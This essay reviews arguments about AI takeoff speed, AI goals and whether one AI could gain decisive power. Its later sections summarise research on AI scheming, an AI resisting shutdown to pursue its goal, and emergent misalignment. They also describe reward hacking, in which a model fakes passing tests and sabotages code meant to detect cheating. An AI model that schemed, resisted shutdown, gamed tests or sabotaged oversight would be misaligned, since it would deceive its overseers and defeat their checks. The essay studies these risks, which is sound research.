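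He uses a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed doubles in two years, and AIs then take over the work of making computers faster. Since they now run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Speed becomes infinite because the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero length. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so computing speed is still finite on that date.

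Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. But he doubts that anyone working on these models believes in literal infinity, and a fast takeoff doesn't require it. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. Over five rounds, capability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This takes 15 months if each round lasts three months, and five weeks if each lasts a week. In the continuous version of this rule, capability would become infinite.

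The shortest practical round of self-improvement therefore limits the speed of takeoff. Ord lists several kinds of round, which differ greatly in how long they take. An AI could design better chips, make the training of its successor more efficient, fine-tune its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or change its harness, the software that connects it to tools. A new chip design doesn't help until a factory has made the chips, whereas a better harness could help almost at once. If most of the possible gains require training a large new model, and this continues to take months, then takeoff could not happen in days, though it could still happen in a year or two.

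Ord makes another point that favours the speed premise. Economists usually model efficiency because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Their equations therefore describe AI labour becoming cheaper and more plentiful, but not smarter. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also choose to work on its intelligence.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

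The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on strong assumptions about growth, even though good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. Plenty of evidence supports his point about ideas, including research cited by Cunningham and colleagues on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort.

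But the reinvestment model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. At r = 1.2, a human team of fixed size would take 1.78 times as long over each doubling as over the one before, yet progress accelerates because the AI workforce doubles in the meantime. The objection succeeds only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, which may well be the case. Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to assume that r is above 1, but the general observation that ideas get harder to find doesn't show that r is below 1.

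Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025 they guessed that if AI did all the research on AI software, there would be about a 60% chance of a software explosion that compressed more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of one that compressed more than ten years into less than one.

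A shortage of computing power for experiments could also hold AI research back. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. If a thousand times as many AI researchers had to share the same machines, most would spend their time waiting. How much this would slow research depends on how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of those colleagues, had earlier tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

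Better algorithms may also be of little use without larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and others found that the benefits of new algorithms have been much larger at large scales, whereas earlier estimates of software progress were generally based on the assumption that the benefit is the same at every scale. In an extreme case, an automated laboratory could keep discovering better algorithms but gain nothing from them until it bought more computers.

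AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process need a hundred times less computing power, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, which is less than a twofold gain. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls on whatever AI can't improve. They think AI will help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with tasks like designing a new architecture.

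Luuk simulates an agent that searches for improvements by choosing which hypothesis to test next. A more intelligent agent chooses better, but a test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it. If 10% of the hypotheses are good, an agent that picks the best one 10% of the time and otherwise guesses will succeed in 19% of its tests. One that picks the best 90% of the time will succeed in 91%. The second agent is nine times as good at choosing but makes progress less than five times as fast. In the simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical domain, where tests are slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

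Some of this result comes from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents can't invent a faster test or learn several things from one result, though good human scientists do both. By his own figures, the bottleneck also seems weakest in digital work, which includes most research on AI software. He is more convincing about what happens afterwards, when an AI tries to develop new technology in the physical world.

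Bottlenecks can also ease as AI spreads through the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two more feedback loops to the usual model: progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if tasks are automated quickly enough. Their model is continuous, so Ord's point about generation times applies to its final stage. Six years is a slow takeoff by most of the definitions in the first section, although the largest gains would come near the end.

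### A sudden new method

Everyone discussed so far assumes that AI will keep improving through the kind of research that companies do now. Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, disagrees. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he argues that superintelligence will come from a method that learns more like a brain, not from language models. He thinks such a system might match a human while running on about one chip. If so, the world already has enough hardware for an enormous number of them, and a lack of computing power would hardly slow anyone down. AI could then jump from unimpressive to superhuman after a small amount of further research, without the gradual acceleration in the models.

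Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that developers will have a weaker version of any new method before they have a complete one. They may combine it with language models, so it joins the existing trend more or less smoothly. He also expects the method to work first at a huge scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

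The history of technology largely supports Greenblatt, because early versions of most inventions are expensive and inefficient. But his reply works only if the weaker version is visibly useful. If a brain-like system did nothing interesting until the last piece was in place, nobody would have a reason to spend billions of dollars on an early one, and the jump would be as sudden as Byrnes fears. It is hard to say how likely this is, and the measurements that follow can't settle it, because they track methods that Byrnes expects a different approach to overtake.

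### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to test whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. They define this as acceleration without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

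The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it plays the same role as r in the reinvestment model. The paper estimates that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1, which is the dividing line.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of software adds about four and a half points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points have to roughly double research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point.

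The authors have almost no direct evidence about how much each point adds to effort, so they estimate it roughly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Because this is below 15%, the authors conclude that feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

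This conclusion could be wrong in either direction. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But the authors also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still triples, putting this figure in the same formula lowers the required gain from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The published numbers are therefore compatible with a loop that has only a seventh of the strength it needs and with one that already has slightly more than it needs. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

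The calculation also averages over a period in which people still did most of the research, while the speed premise is about what happens once AI reaches roughly human level and could do all of it. If an AI handles nine steps out of ten, progress is still limited by how fast people do the tenth, and productivity could rise abruptly when the AI learns to do that step too. A weak feedback loop today is therefore only modest evidence against a strong one later.

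Anthropic, which keeps an index of how much of its own AI research its models lead, reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This counts against an explosion already well under way, but it is a poor test for the early stages of one. In the reinvestment model with r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the pace doesn't double until more than two years after the loop begins to sustain itself.

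METR has tested directly what AI can contribute, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that a further 1% took about 16 hours of human work and cost around $2,500, though it regards the cost estimate as very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test was demanding because contestants had already found the easy improvements, but an AI would have to keep finding improvements beyond the easy ones to sustain an intelligence explosion.

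*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help with an apple harvest. Several well-known researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Terence Tao, have remarked that AI now makes its own contributions to research but picks only the low-hanging fruit. If this continues, each new system will produce a burst of quick gains, and then progress will slow. The crucial question is whether better systems can solve harder problems or only solve the easy ones faster.

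There are some signs that AI can do more demanding research work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Developers also report that recent models beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, though the models still fail most of the complex debugging problems. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tested many and had some success. The resulting model was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. He showed that AI can carry out the routine steps unaided, which is far from showing that it can design a better successor.

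Researchers at AI companies are using the systems more. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the increase began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. These figures show that researchers find AI worth paying for, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. Someone who spends ten times as much may be getting much more done or running many more experiments that fail.

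### What forecasters expect

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study of forecasts by AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. METR asked them how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert thought there was a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These figures are much lower than Forethought's 60%, but they aren't directly comparable, because the forecasters had to allow for the possibility that nobody would automate AI research by then.

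Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident about automation itself. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he says he reluctantly came to believe that AI research will soon be fully automated, and he puts a 60% chance on a system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Investors are making similar bets. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Clark and the investors have financial reasons to be optimistic about the technology. They are also predicting only that AI will do the research, which leaves open how quickly progress would then accelerate.

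Nobody has good enough evidence to give p a precise value. The estimates above are reason to take a takeoff of a year or two seriously, but they don't make it close to certain. A takeoff in days or weeks would require rounds of improvement that take hours or days, along with a further assumption, such as a very large initial boost from automation or a discovery of the sort Byrnes describes.

An acceleration in AI research might also be narrower than the word "takeoff" suggests. In the most likely near-term version, according to Cunningham and colleagues, AI improves very quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and more slowly at everything else. Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer quotes, points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A system like this could be far beyond human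 level at writing software while still depending on people for laboratory work and manufacturing. It is unclear whether its software skills alone would let it or its owners get far ahead of everyone else.

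## Would a rapidly improved AI have goals that lead to catastrophe?

Faster research makes an AI more capable, but it doesn't determine what the AI will use its capabilities for. The reinvestment model doesn't represent the AI's aims, so the doublings would be the same whether those aims were excellent or terrible. The goals premise, that an AI built without prior alignment work will probably have disastrous aims, therefore needs its own argument. MIRI's *The Problem* gives one in a section that hardly mentions how quickly AI will improve.

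Speed might matter indirectly, because an AI that rewrites itself many times has many chances to lose its original goals. However, Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An AI that succeeded in protecting them would come out of a fast takeoff with its original goals, good or bad. The case for catastrophe then depends on whether there is reason to expect those goals to be bad.

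### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal, and these skills are as useful for counting sand as for curing diseases.

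A common objection is that a truly intelligent being would realise counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own pain normally, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit considers such a preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine could be very powerful without being fully rational in that sense.

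The orthogonality thesis, like Muehlhauser's reply to Goertzel, is only about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. The post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, by a co-author of an article in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reconstructs the case for existential risk as resting on two premises, orthogonality and the claim that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. These premises imply only that a superintelligence *might* have a goal at odds with human existence.

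Orthogonality is also good news for alignment researchers, whose work would be hopeless if high intelligence always came with bad goals. Bostrom allows that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though in 2012 he thought it would probably be easier to build one that values only the digits of pi. That was plausible when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand. It is less obvious for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, most of which is about things people care about.

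### Most goals make power useful

Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis, which Caplan accepted, explains why even an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi might be harmful. Bostrom lists five things that are useful for almost any final goal: survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these to petrol, which almost all drivers need wherever they are going.

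The AI that calculates pi would find more digits with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to take the land and energy they use so that these could go to computers. Even a modest goal can lead to the same behaviour. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the AI has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using more resources, it never has a reason to stop.

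Critics reply that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent may have several goals which limit each other. He would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that pursues power would cause a catastrophe only if it wanted power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence don't establish this.

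Gallow tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are random. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

W is a way the world might turn out, P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia does A, and D(W) is how much she wants W. This is the same weighted average as in the house insurance example. Sia's desires are random in the sense that D(W) is drawn separately for each W, from symmetric distributions with the same average. If she has only two acts to choose from, each is then equally likely to be the better one, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone.

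When there are more acts to choose from, or several stages of choice, some choices become more likely than others. One bias is towards acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to many different outcomes has a value close to the average, because good and bad outcomes cancel out, so it is less often the best choice. Another bias is towards keeping options open. Suppose Sia is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she turns down the first.

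A similar calculation supports one item on Bostrom's list, the tendency to preserve one's current desires. Sia can keep her desires and later choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or she can change her desires, in which case she will certainly choose *a*. Because she may also care about whether her desires change, there are three possible results: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If how much she wants each is drawn from the same distribution, each has a one-in-three chance of being her favourite. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she has a two-in-three chance of keeping them.

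Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and he denies that a tendency to keep options open amounts to such a bias. Suppose that Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of the later choices are available only if she plays, so she is likely to risk her life by playing. He concludes that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably lead to existential catastrophe.

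Gallow's results for single decisions are a weak objection to Bostrom, because resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later. His results for decisions in several stages are more relevant, and the 90% in the prize example is a large bias. But Gallow is right that the direction of the bias depends on the situation. Getting rid of people might give Sia more options by removing a threat, or it might give her fewer, since other agents continually present her with new decisions.

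*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of Bostrom's thesis. Tarsney also uses random goals and finds that power, under several definitions, is a convergent goal. However, an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, whether control of a bank is better than control of a laboratory depends on what the agent wants. The thesis is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it liked best, so such power is useful whatever its goal.

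If a fast takeoff put near-absolute power within an AI's reach, instrumental convergence would be a better guide to its behaviour than it is for systems that have to get along with everyone else. But Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, whereas an AI might also care about how it reaches them. An AI that objects to coercion has a reason to refuse absolute power, much as Thorstad refuses to rob the bank. Convergence therefore explains how a harmless-sounding goal could become dangerous when an AI has no other values to restrain it, but it doesn't show that a real AI would lack such values.

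### Nearly right values may not be good enough

Developers will presumably try to give an AI good values and may get them nearly right. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that this might not be enough, because human value is "fragile", meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin everything. For example, an AI that cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom might fill the future with one wonderful moment, repeated forever.

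Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this is an odd way for values to be fragile. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. But people forget noses when they draw from memory, and AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, somebody might leave out boredom when writing down human values by hand, but a system that learns values from a great deal of data would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong. Grace can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

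She also points out that people's values differ, and would probably still differ however long people reflected on them. "Human values" therefore cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, its control of the future would be no worse, on average, than control by some other human.

Her comparison with faces is persuasive about what an AI would learn, but less so about what it would do with what it had learned. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful planner looks for the plan that scores highest, and a slightly inaccurate measure may be badly wrong about that plan. Belrose and Pope (2024) unintentionally give a good example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it searches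 through enough plans, they expect it to choose something like having the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They use this to argue that searching harder doesn't have to produce cunning plans, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers. They may well be right, but the plan they expect would still leave patients without their operations.

Thorstad quotes a more alarming medical example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it gives every living person several tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, it refused on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He argues that nobody should assume a superintelligence would need to be given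 its goals as crude instructions, since language models already show considerable moral understanding.

*The Problem* anticipates this reply by pointing out that an AI may answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. This is correct, and what a model says in a conversation where it has nothing to gain by giving everyone tumours is weak evidence of what a different system would do if it had something to gain. Still, Thorstad has a good answer to Russell's example as it stands, because the failure in it comes from taking an instruction too literally, and language models are fairly good at avoiding that. His answer doesn't rule out an AI that understands human values perfectly well and doesn't share them.

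### Few possible minds are friendly

The counting argument is meant to show that this is likely. It holds that vastly more goals would be bad for people than good, so unless somebody has a way of selecting the good ones, an AI will probably end up with a bad one. *The Problem* compares possible goals to lottery tickets, where most tickets lose and being ignorant of the details doesn't make the odds 50–50.

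Goertzel was unconvinced by an early version of this argument, about minds picked at random. Belrose and Pope criticise a newer version from Carlsmith's report on "schemers", AIs that behave well in training only because they expect this to help them gain power later. According to this version, an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

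Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to get all the examples right and answer the remaining problems in any way at all is

19,999^99,999,008

Almost all the ways a network could fit a set of addition examples give nonsense on new problems. A network trained on such examples learned to solve problems it had never seen, but the counting argument implies that it should have memorised the examples and learned nothing about addition. Tom Goldstein and colleagues did find networks that memorise, by deliberately rewarding failure on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training from similar starting points reached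 98.5%, so its results are evidently not a random draw from everything that fits the examples.

Belrose and Pope argue that the underlying mistake is treating every possibility as equally likely when one doesn't know better. The post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, from May 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which involves a triangle with equal sides whose corners touch the edge of a circle, and a straight line drawn across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Picking a line or a goal "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the process.

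Defenders have a good reply to the parody. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued for counting the settings of a network's weights that produce each rule, which favours simple rules because more settings produce them. Correct addition is simpler than memorising 992 answers and making up the rest, so this method predicts that networks will learn to add. But it doesn't predict that they will learn the right goals, because "be helpful" may be more complicated than many of the alternatives.

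A failure to learn the right goals can also be harder to detect than a failure to learn addition. A network that hasn't learned to add gets new problems wrong, and its developers notice. A highly capable AI that had goals its developers didn't intend, and understood that it was in training, could give the right answer every time because this would be the best way to achieve those goals. The successes of machine learning are therefore evidence that training produces the right behaviour in situations like those in training, but weaker evidence about what such an AI would do with a real opportunity to take control.

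Another commenter replied by citing an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right and ignored the coin when they moved it. Putting the coin elsewhere in about 2% of training rounds was enough to fix this. Many strange rules would also have fit both kinds of round, but the AI learned to get the coin. This suggests that developers can correct a wrong goal with a small change to training if they know which situations to include. The AI in the game was far too simple to deceive anyone, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same fix would work on one that could.

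In the discussion below the 2026 post, its author offers a useful comparison. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily because they are useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that is as reliable at producing AIs that don't kill people as evolution is at producing legs. The author grants that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers actually train AI.

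One of the author's critics in that discussion reached a surprisingly similar conclusion. The critic thought the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly had thousands of zeros after the decimal point. After allowing for what a model learns from human text and later training, the critic put the chance at perhaps 50%, using numbers that were admittedly the first to come to mind. On this view, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on how much training changes the odds, and we can't work that out by counting. Counting does, however, put the burden of proof on anyone who expects good goals to appear by default. Belrose and Pope estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems far too confident, for the same reason that certainty that scheming will arise does.

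### Goals may be weak or local

So far both sides have mostly assumed that an advanced AI will pursue a goal consistently, but Grace doubts this. The arguments about convergence work best for a "utility maximizer", which always takes the action it expects to best achieve its goals. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculations would be impossible, so real systems are somewhere on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A system near the other end would renovate the house and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

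Grace thinks many useful systems may fall well short of being utility maximizers. One system could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules about what to do in each situation, without ever looking for a new way to make houses tidy. Another could make business plans for Walmart and predict its competitors' behaviour because it had learned to do so, without trying to manipulate everyone's brain to increase sales. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to ones who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If utility maximizers are as dangerous as proponents believe, companies have another reason not to build them.

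Goals can also be limited in time. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't stop to save up for chess lessons. Taking over the world is a slow way to achieve most short-term aims. Grace notes that even people rarely plan a hundred years ahead.

*The Problem* replies that solving difficult problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Long projects keep running into obstacles, so an AI can finish one only if it is good at getting around them and keeps trying. The paper gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but finds a new way to pursue a win whatever its opponent does. AI companies are also trying to build systems that pursue goals, because customers will pay for them.

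This argument is convincing about persistence, and it applies particularly well to a fast takeoff, since an AI that does AI research without human help must be able to manage a long project. But Stockfish also supports Grace's position. It chooses every move to win the game, yet it never tries to get a faster computer, because it only considers moves on the board. The issue is how much of the world an AI would take into account in pursuing its goal. A research system has to deal with computers, budgets and people, so it would consider much more than Stockfish does, but it wouldn't necessarily consider everything or pursue its goal indefinitely. Grace's point about incentives is weaker than it looks, because a company might reasonably prefer the less ambitious system only until a competitor's more ambitious one started doing better.

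### What training has actually produced

*The Problem* supports its prediction about goals with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people didn't end up wanting this above all else. They wanted things that used to go along with it, such as sweet and fatty food, and when they learned to make junk food, they ate it even though it was bad for them. Similarly, an AI might learn to want something that went along with success in training and then pursue it in ways that nobody intended.

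Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, observes that no engineer was overseeing evolution. AI developers can stop training, test the system in clever ways and change what they are doing, and they have to produce something customers want to use. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that their claim about alien preferences rests on the analogy with evolution instead of on evidence. The analogy shows that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another, but it gives little indication of how often this will happen when the people doing the selecting are watching for it.

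Experiments have produced many small examples of AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to open chests with keys, and when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of a particular face of the red block, so it turned the block on its side. Thorstad argues that no known example comes close to the kind of failure a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems.

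Two experiments from 2025 used more capable models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, the model that Thorstad later questioned about cancer, on 6,000 programming tasks. Every example answer contained a security flaw that the user wasn't told about. When the researchers then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

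Nobody had trained the model to be hostile to people, so this is a real case of unintended generalisation in a system that understands ethics. But the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, and the model gave acceptable answers most of the time. Its saying that AI should enslave humans also doesn't show that it had a lasting goal of doing so. The result could even be encouraging for alignment, since training on a narrow set of good examples might lead to good behaviour more broadly.

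In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar effect in more realistic training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training process where they knew cheating would work. For example, the model could end a program early so that it appeared to have passed its tests. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways it had not been rewarded for. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked on tasks by itself.

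The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks that allowed it, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary models do this. They could also see the sabotage, which might not be possible with a much more capable system. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. That a change of wording had such a large effect on what the model learned about how to behave in general is hard to reconcile with either the idea that training almost always produces alien goals whatever developers do or the idea that good goals come automatically. No experiment on present models can establish whether such a remedy would still work on a system far more intelligent than its developers.

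## Would a fast takeoff give one AI more power than everyone else?

An AI with bad aims can cause a catastrophe only if nobody can stop it. The power premise is that a fast takeoff will make an AI unstoppable. For that to happen, the AI has to get well ahead in capability, use its lead to gain control of resources such as money, computers, factories and weapons, and prevent anyone from taking them back. An actor that does all three has a decisive advantage.

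A large lead doesn't guarantee dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) uses this example to suggest that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might also hold back. But AI would allow far better surveillance than anyone had in the 1940s, so such a country might keep its monopoly without a war. An AI in power might also be harder to overthrow than a king, because it could reprogram its servants to want to obey.

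### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Whether a six-month lead matters depends on how fast everyone is moving. If two projects grow at the same steady rate and one is a time L behind the other, the ratio between their capabilities is

lead factor = 2^(L / T)

where T is the time each project takes to double its capability.

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
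| One year | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.12 | 2 |
| One month | 2 | 64 |
| One week | 20 | 67 million |

If growth accelerates, the factor rises even when the lag stays the same. For example, in the reinvestment model with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, if a rival starts the same process six months after the leader, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's at that point. 49 months after the leader started, its software is 64 times as efficient, although the rival is still six months behind.

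Being 64 times as capable as the nearest rival is not the same as being more capable than everyone else combined. Suppose the rest of the world together starts out N times as capable as the project. The project catches up after

log₂(N) / (1/T_project − 1/T_world)

If N is 1,000 and the project doubles every month while the world doubles every year, the project catches up in about 11 months. If the world doubles every two months, it takes 20. If both grow at the same rate, the project never catches up, however fast that rate is. A decisive advantage of this kind therefore requires a project to grow much faster than the rest of the world for some time.

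### The 2008 debate about locality

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether one project could gain more power than everyone else. Hanson guessed that an economy run by machine minds might double every week to month. At that speed even a short lead would be overwhelming, so he needed a reason to think that no project would get far ahead on its own.

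Hanson argued that progress depends on a great many people and spreads among them. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone should find it more believable for an AI.

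The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Engelbart had understood the key ideas long before almost anyone else, but Hanson thought that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. This distinction seems fair, since using a mouse does very little to improve a person's ability to invent the next device.

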